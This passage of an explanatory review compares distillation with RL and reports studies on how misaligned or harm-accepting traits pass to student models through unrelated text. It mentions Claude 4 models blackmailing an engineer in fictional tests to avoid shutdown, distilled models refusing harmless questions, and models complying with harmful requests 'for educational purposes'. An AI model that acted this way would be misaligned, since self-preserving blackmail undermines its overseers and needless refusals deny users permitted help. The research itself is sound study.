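SFT students misbehaved a little over half as often as their teachers, while students trained on-policy with the teacher's probabilities did so nearly four fifths as often. An outsider who trains a model on ChatGPT's text is using SFT, so text alone can pass on a good deal of a trait, even after a filter has removed every visible sign of it. The on-policy result wasn't simply due to the student repeating its own occasional bad answers. When Askin and colleagues also filtered the student's answers before each update, Llama misbehaved just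 as often, at 39.6% compared with 39.3% without that filter.

They then separated the teacher's influence from that of the text. In a narrower test on medical and sports questions, the original Llama misbehaved 6.7% of the time. After training to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on everyday prompts, it misbehaved 71.5% of the time. The rate was 28.0% when the training text was the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems, and 21.8% when it was the correct solutions supplied with the problems. The supplied solutions had no connection with the teacher, so the trait passed through the probabilities alone, though the mathematics text limited how much of it Llama picked up.

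Good behaviour passed to students more completely. Askin and colleagues misaligned assistants, then trained each to match its original version on the everyday prompts. Llama's rate of misbehaviour fell from 75.3% to 0.4%. It fell to 3.3% even when the training text consisted of the harmful answers that had misaligned the model. This is possible because the student learns the teacher's probabilities at each point in the text, and a well-behaved teacher gives a harmful continuation a low probability. SFT on the same text would have reinforced the harmful answers.

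The students may have been recovering old habits rather than learning new ones, since each had been a well-behaved assistant before the researchers misaligned it. Askin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The harmful trait also came from SFT, not RLHF. The experiments show that a student can pick up a teacher's general behaviour from unrelated answers, but they don't measure how much of RLHF's effect would pass to a base model.

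### Does a trait pass to a different base model?

In those experiments, the teacher and student started as the same model. Earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from apparently unrelated data, had mostly found reliable transfer only in such pairs. In one example, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that liked owls came to prefer owls too. If a shared starting point were always necessary, a Llama model trained on ChatGPT's answers would pick up little from ChatGPT in this way.

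Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that a trait can pass between models from different developers. They made two versions of Qwen3 32B, one more willing to accept harm to people and one less. They tested the models in scenarios where the model manages an operation and must choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided the harm 50.6% of the time, the harm-accepting version 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version 56.3%.

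Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, and trained smaller models on those answers. This training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT can shift a model's opinions through the views expressed in its training answers, but the teachers' answers here expressed no view on the matter being tested.

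Granite 4.1 8B, an IBM model, avoided harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. The effect was weaker with a pair of teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite showed almost no effect with that pair. On two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests, the teachers didn't differ significantly, so there was little difference to pass on, and the students showed no consistent pattern.

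Part of the effect came from a small number of tokens. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training loss, the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap between the Qwen students fell from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't reduce either gap much. Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't remove the difference between the students.

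Later preference training with DPO on general safety comparisons narrowed the gap in harm avoidance from 16.6 points to 7.0. Granite then avoided harm 65.5% of the time if it had copied the harm-accepting teacher and 72.5% if it had copied the original.

After SFT on the same safety prompts, the Granite model that had copied the original teacher avoided harm 7.6% of the time, down from 44.7%, and complied with far more harmful requests. The contrast with DPO favours a preference step, but it may be due as much to the dataset as to the training method, since the better of two answers can still be a poor one to imitate.

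### Refusals and admissions of ignorance

Copying looks less promising when refusals are measured directly. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested student models that already refused harmful requests. Distillation on harmless tasks made them more useful, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The new answers they trained on did nothing to reinforce refusals.

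A student can even end up less safe than both its teacher and the model it was trained from. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a Llama model trained only on a medical assistant's answers. The student gave unsafe answers to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 33 for its teacher and 23 for Llama before the training. The teacher's unsafe answers could explain why the training made Llama less safe, but not why the student did worse than its teacher.

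*DART* (2026) reports a similar loss on questions about when people from different groups should receive different treatment. The student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper's hypothesis is that distillation passes on explicit knowledge of a task but loses implicit constraints. Tang and Yen's results count against this as a general rule, because their students picked up the teachers' attitude to harm even though it was never explicit in the answers.

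When the training answers deal with safety, the choice of teacher affects how safe the student becomes. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students that learned from different reasoning models reached different levels of safety, and larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students.

A copy can also refuse questions it should answer. According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while ordinary instruction-tuned models refused 0.52%. The distilled models did better on privacy, leaking private information in 49.7% of cases in one test, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models. But when asked about events after their training data ended, the distilled models declined to answer only 8.15% of the time. Schulman expected a copy to guess on this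 kind of question.

On-policy distillation may avoid some of these mistakes. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher made so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student became safer without picking up the needless refusals. For safety training, a student can therefore be better than an exact copy of its teacher.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

A developer may also want values to carry over to situations that the training answers never covered. Anthropic's own RLHF didn't fully achieve this. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to gaps in the safety training. Most of that training was RLHF on ordinary chats, which had been enough for chatbots but didn't prepare the models to act on their own with software tools.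 Even a perfect copy of such a model would have had the same gap.

To reduce the misbehaviour, the researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them with SFT. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because that model was poor at evaluating such situations.

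Claude wrote better answers when given an extra instruction, for example to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. The researchers removed the instruction before training, so the student saw only the answers, which discussed the ethics of the choice more fully. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. The assistant had refused to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, so most of the improvement came from the explanations.

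But this training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have thought the problem solved. It still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

A dataset that looked much less like the test worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, with no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave and why. The misbehaviour rate was about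 1% with that revision and 19% without it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before any chat training. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In smaller Claude models, the benefit of the documents lasted through later RL on harmlessness.

Models also learned the constitution more reliably from the documents than from chats containing the same information. Those trained on chats recalled it less well and did worse on tests of whether they fabricated information. The researchers suggest that answering questions about unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up. This is close to Schulman's explanation of hallucination and suggests another remedy, supplying new facts in the form used in pre-training before teaching the assistant to answer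 questions about them.

Most of these experiments used SFT on answers that Claude had written, which is a form of copying. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects in RL with suitable rewards, so the content of the answers seems to have mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. However, the researchers don't regard their methods as a replacement for good RL, and they tested only a limited range of situations. Someone copying Claude from outside could also ask it for ethical advice, but would have to think of doing so. Its answers to programming questions would contain very little ethical reasoning.

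### The dispute over Chinese models

Companies are already copying assistants on a large scale. In a September 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

Sources disagree about how much distillation explains Chinese models' progress. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a report that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

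Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B further. A project like this shows that copying took place, but not what it contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the finished model with a version that had the same base and the same later training but no copied answers.

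The companies haven't published full training recipes, so outsiders can't make that comparison. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out months after R1's first release, so outsiders can't tell from the agencies' list which models were used for which version. DeepSeek has also described using RL to teach R1 to reason. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax took material for both SFT and RL from American models. If one of their models now behaves like Claude, the cause could be copied answers, copied judgements used as rewards, or the company's own RL.

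Most of the argument is also about capability, but a copy's habits and values may follow a different pattern, as the refusal experiments show. The copied answers may also become less informative, because the agencies advise American companies to alter their models' responses slightly when they suspect distillation. A student could then learn from a version of the teacher that ordinary users never see.

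## What must be added to copying for it to generalise as RL does?

Users constantly give assistants prompts unlike their training data, and RL has often beaten copying on such prompts. But in some of the experiments that showed this, the copying model had few answers to learn from, or the answers left out the reasoning. With better data, copying has sometimes matched RL. Other methods are mostly copying but add one feature of RL, such as having the model being trained write the answers it learns from.

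### RLHF on unfamiliar prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compares SFT with RLHF on two tasks, using LLaMA 7B. For summarising, the researchers trained models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. For following instructions, they tested the SFT and PPO models that Dubois and colleagues had released on two new sets of prompts: AlpacaEval, a mix of everyday requests, and "sequential instructions", which ask for several steps that often build on each other. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

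RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but this doesn't show that it generalises better, because its performance could still fall just as much when the prompts change. On news articles and AlpacaEval, the two models' win rates against the reference answers fell by about the same amount. The RLHF model's win rate fell much less only on sequential instructions. Longer answers may have helped it there, since PPO had more than doubled their length, and a longer answer has more room to complete every step.

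Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model without RL, to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. This beat RLHF at summarising both Reddit posts and news, but did worse on all the instruction tests. The reward model predicted human choices almost as well for news summaries (71.6%) as for Reddit ones (75.8%). Some of RLHF's advantage on new inputs can therefore come from a reward model that is still accurate on them, and using one doesn't require RL.

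RLHF also made the summaries less varied. When each model summarised the same post 16 times, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A larger KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to its SFT starting point, made the summaries worse and reduced their variety further.

### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found a much sharper contrast. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. The prompt always stated the current rules.

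In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A king, a jack and two 2s, for example, make 24 as 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 under the training rule and as 13 + 11 + 2 − 2 under the test rule. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to answer with "left" or "right" instead.

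| Test under the new rule | Starting score | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation scores are the percentage of steps that were correct. A student that kept answering "north" when the rules allowed only "left" and "right" would score close to zero, so the drop to 1.3% doesn't necessarily mean that it had lost the ability to navigate. The copied answers all followed one rule, so the student could learn to reproduce them without using the rule in the prompt. But RL training also used a single rule, yet it improved performance under the new one.

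Chu and colleagues ran SFT before RL because this copying step stabilised the format of the model's answers, which helped RL. A program checked each answer to determine the reward, so the experiment is better evidence about RL with checkable rewards than about RLHF.

### Enough answers, from the right model

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues argue that comparisons between RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often give RL more data. In their RL run, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight solutions to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems, whereas SFT often uses one solution per problem. RL on mathematics raised the base model's average score on 12 sets of questions outside mathematics, in areas such as science and planning, from 33.8 to 43.8.

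They then trained the same base model to copy solutions from two sources: Qwen3-14B, which is a stronger model, and the RL-trained model itself.

| Solutions copied | All from Qwen3-14B | All from the RL-trained model | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| As many as RL used, about 138,000, including wrong ones | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

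A student trained on an intermediate set of about 39,600 correct solutions from the RL-trained model came close to RL. In the small set, the best mixture was 70% solutions from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B. In the large set, the best split was 90% to 10%.

The mixture's lead over RL is too small to show that copying is better. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. When they repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5, a tie that is still a strong result for SFT.

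Longer training doesn't explain the improvement from more data. Scores fell when the researchers repeated a smaller set of solutions to keep the amount of computing about the same. About 98,600 of the solutions in the large set had wrong final answers, and the student was trained to copy these too, rather than to avoid them. They seem to have helped because most of their reasoning was sound. Two Qwen models rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of a sample. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones only changed the average from 43.7 to 43.4.

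More solutions per problem also show the student more ways to solve it. Another model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, such as working backwards from a contradiction or counting cases. The RL-trained model's solutions covered 101 of these methods with one solution per problem and 132 with eight. When Hou and colleagues removed solutions that used the rarer methods, the student used those methods less on new questions and got fewer answers right with them.

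They also prove a version of this for a very simple one-layer network. RL rewards every correct method equally, so the network learns them all. SFT follows the frequencies in the data, so the network learns a method well only if enough of the recorded solutions use it.

RL also has the advantage of learning nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, a filter that SFT lacks. When Hou and colleagues dropped the problems that the model had never solved during RL, SFT on the remaining 10,000 or so generalised better, despite having less data. The harm from training on unsolved problems resembles the harm from training on unknown facts. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that also read images, likewise tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. According to Hou and colleagues, it attributes part of RL's advantage to a preference for problems of medium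 difficulty.

But the copies that matched RL had learned mostly from a model that RL had already trained. Training the student on 138,000 of Qwen3-14B's solutions instead of about 15,000 raised its score by less than two points. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what RL has added, given enough samples from an RL-trained version of the student's own base model, but it doesn't show that developers can do without RL. Training an unrelated base model to copy ChatGPT is much like training the student to copy Qwen3-14B.

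Answer format may also account for some of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the student that copied one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the student probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. MMLU-Pro and a close variant of it account for more than two thirds of the nine-point gap between this student and the RL-trained model. Copying from the RL-trained model may have helped partly by teaching a student to finish its answers properly.

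### Longer training and visible reasoning

Hou and colleagues made only one pass through their data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that one pass can be too few to judge SFT fairly. They trained Qwen3-14B's base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on some other tasks and become worse at others, which is the usual finding.

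They then continued training to eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, scores fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. The model's answers became very long during the dip, because it kept exploring unproductive paths, and grew shorter as the scores recovered. A researcher who stopped during the dip would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

Ren and colleagues found that, for the same number of training steps, a model trained on eight passes over 2,500 problems scored 59.9% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Using more problems also helped when they kept the number of passes at eight. Hou and colleagues, however, found that new solutions help more than repeated ones. They used different base models from Ren and colleagues and trained on several times as many solutions in total. Repetition may help most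 while a model is still learning to write long solutions.

They also varied what the solutions contained. The last column of this table gives a reward model's average score for answers to everyday requests, used as a proxy for human preference.

| Training data for the Qwen3-14B base model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming | Science | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 0.53 |
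| Mathematics, with full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 1.42 |
| The same solutions, final write-up only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 2.11 |
| A simple number game, with full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 1.36 |
| NuminaMath, a lower-quality set of solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | −0.45 |

Copying full solutions to the number game improved the student model's performance in science and programming, although the game contains neither. Ren and colleagues think the student learned general habits, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Weaker base models often copied only the length of the solutions. Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning of this kind, which may explain part of their result.

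The model that copied only the final write-ups, without the reasoning, scored highest on everyday requests. Copying the full reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, after reasoning that justified it with phrases such as "for educational purposes". The same training can therefore make a student model generalise well in science but badly in safety.

Copying on a larger scale has produced strong reasoning models. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports scores for Qwen2.5 models trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek had trained with RL. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% and the 14-billion-parameter student scored 69.7%. Hou and colleagues used RL to bring a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 14.2%, though with far less data. For a small model, copying a teacher trained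 with RL can evidently work better than a modest amount of direct RL.

### Learning from the best of several attempts

If answers close to the student's own are easier to learn from, the student could write *n* answers itself and learn from the one a reward model ranks highest. This is called best-of-*n* distillation.

It is possible to calculate what the student should aim for. Rank all the answers the model might give to a prompt, and let *u* be the share of them that a particular answer beats. The best of *n* attempts ranks below *u* only if every attempt does, so

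$$P(\text{best of } n \text{ ranks below } u) = u^n$$

With 16 attempts, half of the selected answers come from the top 4.2% of what the model would write. Selection depends only on the ranking, so a reward model does no harm by exaggerating how much better one answer is than another, as long as it ranks them correctly.

In AlpacaFarm, ordinary SFT on the selected answers kept only part of the benefit of selection. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines the forward KL divergence of SFT with the reverse KL in its loss, so the student also learns from its own mistakes.

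BOND doesn't need a large *n* at each step, because the effect of selection compounds. If a model has learned to answer as well as its best of four, then picking the best of four answers from the new model is equivalent to picking the best of 16 from the old one, since $(u^4)^4 = u^{16}$. Sessa and colleagues therefore keep updating the starting point as the model improves. On Google's Gemma models, BOND did better than other RLHF algorithms. They class BOND itself as RLHF, and it needs a reward model, which someone copying a finished assistant may not have.

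### Rewriting the teacher's answers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, keep the teacher's solution but have the student put it in its own words. Asking the student to rewrite an answer isn't enough, because the result may look like the student's writing while still containing tokens that it would rarely choose. Their method, hinted decoding, works one token at a time:

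1. The student reads the question and the correct solution, and gives a probability to each possible next token.
2. It does the same after reading only the question.
3. The method combines the two sets of probabilities. Where the version with the solution is almost certain of the next token, it has more influence, which keeps the important steps right. Where it is unsure, the version without the solution has more influence, which keeps the student's style.
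4. When the reasoning is finished, the student writes the final answer without seeing the solution. If the answer is wrong, the researchers discard the whole text.

They also changed the SFT loss, because a low probability can mean two different things. Suppose the student gave a recorded token a probability of 0.01. If it thought 100 tokens were equally likely, that token was no surprise. If it was 99% sure of a different token, the recorded one goes against what it has learned. Ordinary SFT gives both cases the same loss of 4.6. Zhang and colleagues add the entropy of the student's prediction, which measures how unsure it was, to the token's log-probability:

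$$\varphi = \log p(\text{token}) + H(p)$$

This gives 0 in the first case and about −4.5 in the second, and their loss puts almost no weight on tokens with strongly negative values. With both changes, SFT generalised better than DPO and similar methods that train on stored pairs. But the tokens that go against the student's predictions may be the ones that teach it a new habit or fact. Reducing their influence protects the student's existing knowledge, but could also stop it from learning how the teacher differs.

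### The teacher marks the student's answers

RL usually gives one score to a whole answer. If the student makes an arithmetic mistake in the third line of a solution, the score shows that the solution failed, but not which line was wrong. Copying gives feedback on every token, but only on text that another model wrote, whereas on-policy distillation gives feedback on every token of the student's own text.

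Agarwal and colleagues studied the method and several possible losses for it in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). Thinking Machines uses the reverse KL, as Askin and colleagues did. It turns the reverse KL into a reward for each token the student writes, $\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}$. An RL update then makes high-reward tokens more likely and low-reward tokens less likely.

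Suppose the student would write "multiply" as its next word with probability 0.6 and "notice" with probability 0.3, while the teacher would give them 0.05 and 0.9. The reward is log(0.05/0.6), or −2.5, if the student writes "multiply", and log(0.9/0.3), or +1.1, if it writes "notice".

Thinking Machines gives a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the words that started the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from what the student had already written. RL would have penalised the whole response.

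The method also needs little computing. The teacher only has to process the answer, which takes much less computing than generating one, and training can use unfinished answers because each token has its own reward. In its technical report, the Qwen team compared the method with RL on a small model that had already been trained to copy a teacher's answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | GPU hours |
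|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | — |
| Then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The student did better than it did with RL, using a tenth of the computing. But that figure leaves out the computing used to train the teacher.

Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B's base model on 400,000 copied answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. The company estimates that SFT would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth as much computing as SFT if the copied answers already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher first had to write them. Nobody ran the larger SFT experiment, so both ratios depend on SFT continuing to improve along its earlier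 trend.

The method supplements copying with feedback on the student's own mistakes. As with RL, the student must first do some ordinary copying, because the teacher can't reinforce tokens that the student would never write.

A higher-scoring teacher isn't always a useful one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already met in training. Hou and colleagues similarly found that, for SFT, a closely related teacher was more useful than a stronger one, though a little of the stronger teacher's data still helped.

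Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as increasingly common in training reasoning models and agents, and cite reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. It suits developers who own both the teacher and student models. An outsider who can only read ChatGPT's replies can't find out what probability it would have given to each word of a student's answer.

### Showing the student what to avoid

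Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, designed a method for that outsider. It needs only the teacher's text:

1. Before any training, the student answers every prompt once.
2. The student trains briefly on the teacher's answers with SFT.
3. DPO then trains it on pairs in which the teacher's answer is always preferred and the student's original answer is always rejected.

No judge compares the answers, because a small student's answer is nearly always worse than a leading model's. The rejected answers come from the student itself, so that training discourages mistakes it makes rather than errors that only some other model might make.

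Chen and colleagues tested SODA with GPT-5 as the teacher and four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, as students. They trained the students on ordinary chat prompts and used GPT-4o to score the results. SODA matched or beat earlier methods in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set. It also trained ten times faster than the main competing method, which trains a second network to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and rewards the student when that network mistakes its answers for the teacher's.

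It isn't obvious why SODA should beat SFT, because Swamy and colleagues proved that a related method, which also rejects the student's own answers, makes the same average update as SFT. That method takes its rejected answers from the student as it currently is, whereas SODA takes them from the student before training and never changes them. SODA therefore keeps training the student against its original answers even as it stops giving them. DPO also puts most weight on pairs that the student still ranks wrongly. For both reasons, the updates from rejected answers need not cancel out as they do in the proof.

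Training on these pairs can also change the student's style without making its answers more accurate. If GPT-5's answers are longer or contain more headings than the student's, DPO may exaggerate that difference, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings. GPT-4o might then give the exaggerated style higher scores. SODA's results are therefore good evidence that rejected answers help a student score better with a judge, but weaker evidence that they make the student more accurate.

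### Do the same remedies work for human preferences?

The results from Chu, Hou and Ren, and most results for on-policy distillation, come from tasks whose answers a program can check. Human preferences are harder to copy this way because nobody can automatically discard bad answers, and the judge can be wrong.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) studied which addition to copying matters when the data are preferences. They used prompts and answers from an Anthropic RLHF dataset and trained a reward model to stand in for the human judges. Small Pythia models then learned either from the stored pairs with DPO or from their own new answers, ranked by a separate preference model. The second method did better, consistent with Swamy and colleagues' results on summaries.

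Researchers have usually credited this advantage to the new answers, but the separate preference model also matters. Zhang, Zhou and Cai found that the preference model judged new answers more accurately than the DPO model did, although both had learned from the same pairs. They then used the preference model without new answers, to estimate how likely it was that the winning answer in each stored pair was better. They trained the DPO model on these estimates instead of only on which answer had won.

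If the preference model is only 70% sure that an answer is better, the student should favour that answer by a limited amount. Ordinary DPO treats every winner as certain, so its loss keeps falling as the student's preference grows more extreme. With labels that reflect the preference model's uncertainty, the student did about as well as the one trained on its own answers, and training took about 42% less time. So when a student learns from preferences, a better judge can replace some of what it would learn from its own mistakes. But the verdicts came from a reward model, and human judges are less consistent.

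A version of Hou and colleagues' test would settle the question for RLHF. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT on human summaries and on Davinci003's answers, but they didn't train a student on the RLHF model's own answers, which is the kind of data that let copying catch up in mathematics. Someone could sample many answers per prompt from AlpacaFarm's PPO model, train LLaMA 7B on them, and test whether the copy keeps the PPO model's lead over ordinary SFT on sequential instructions.
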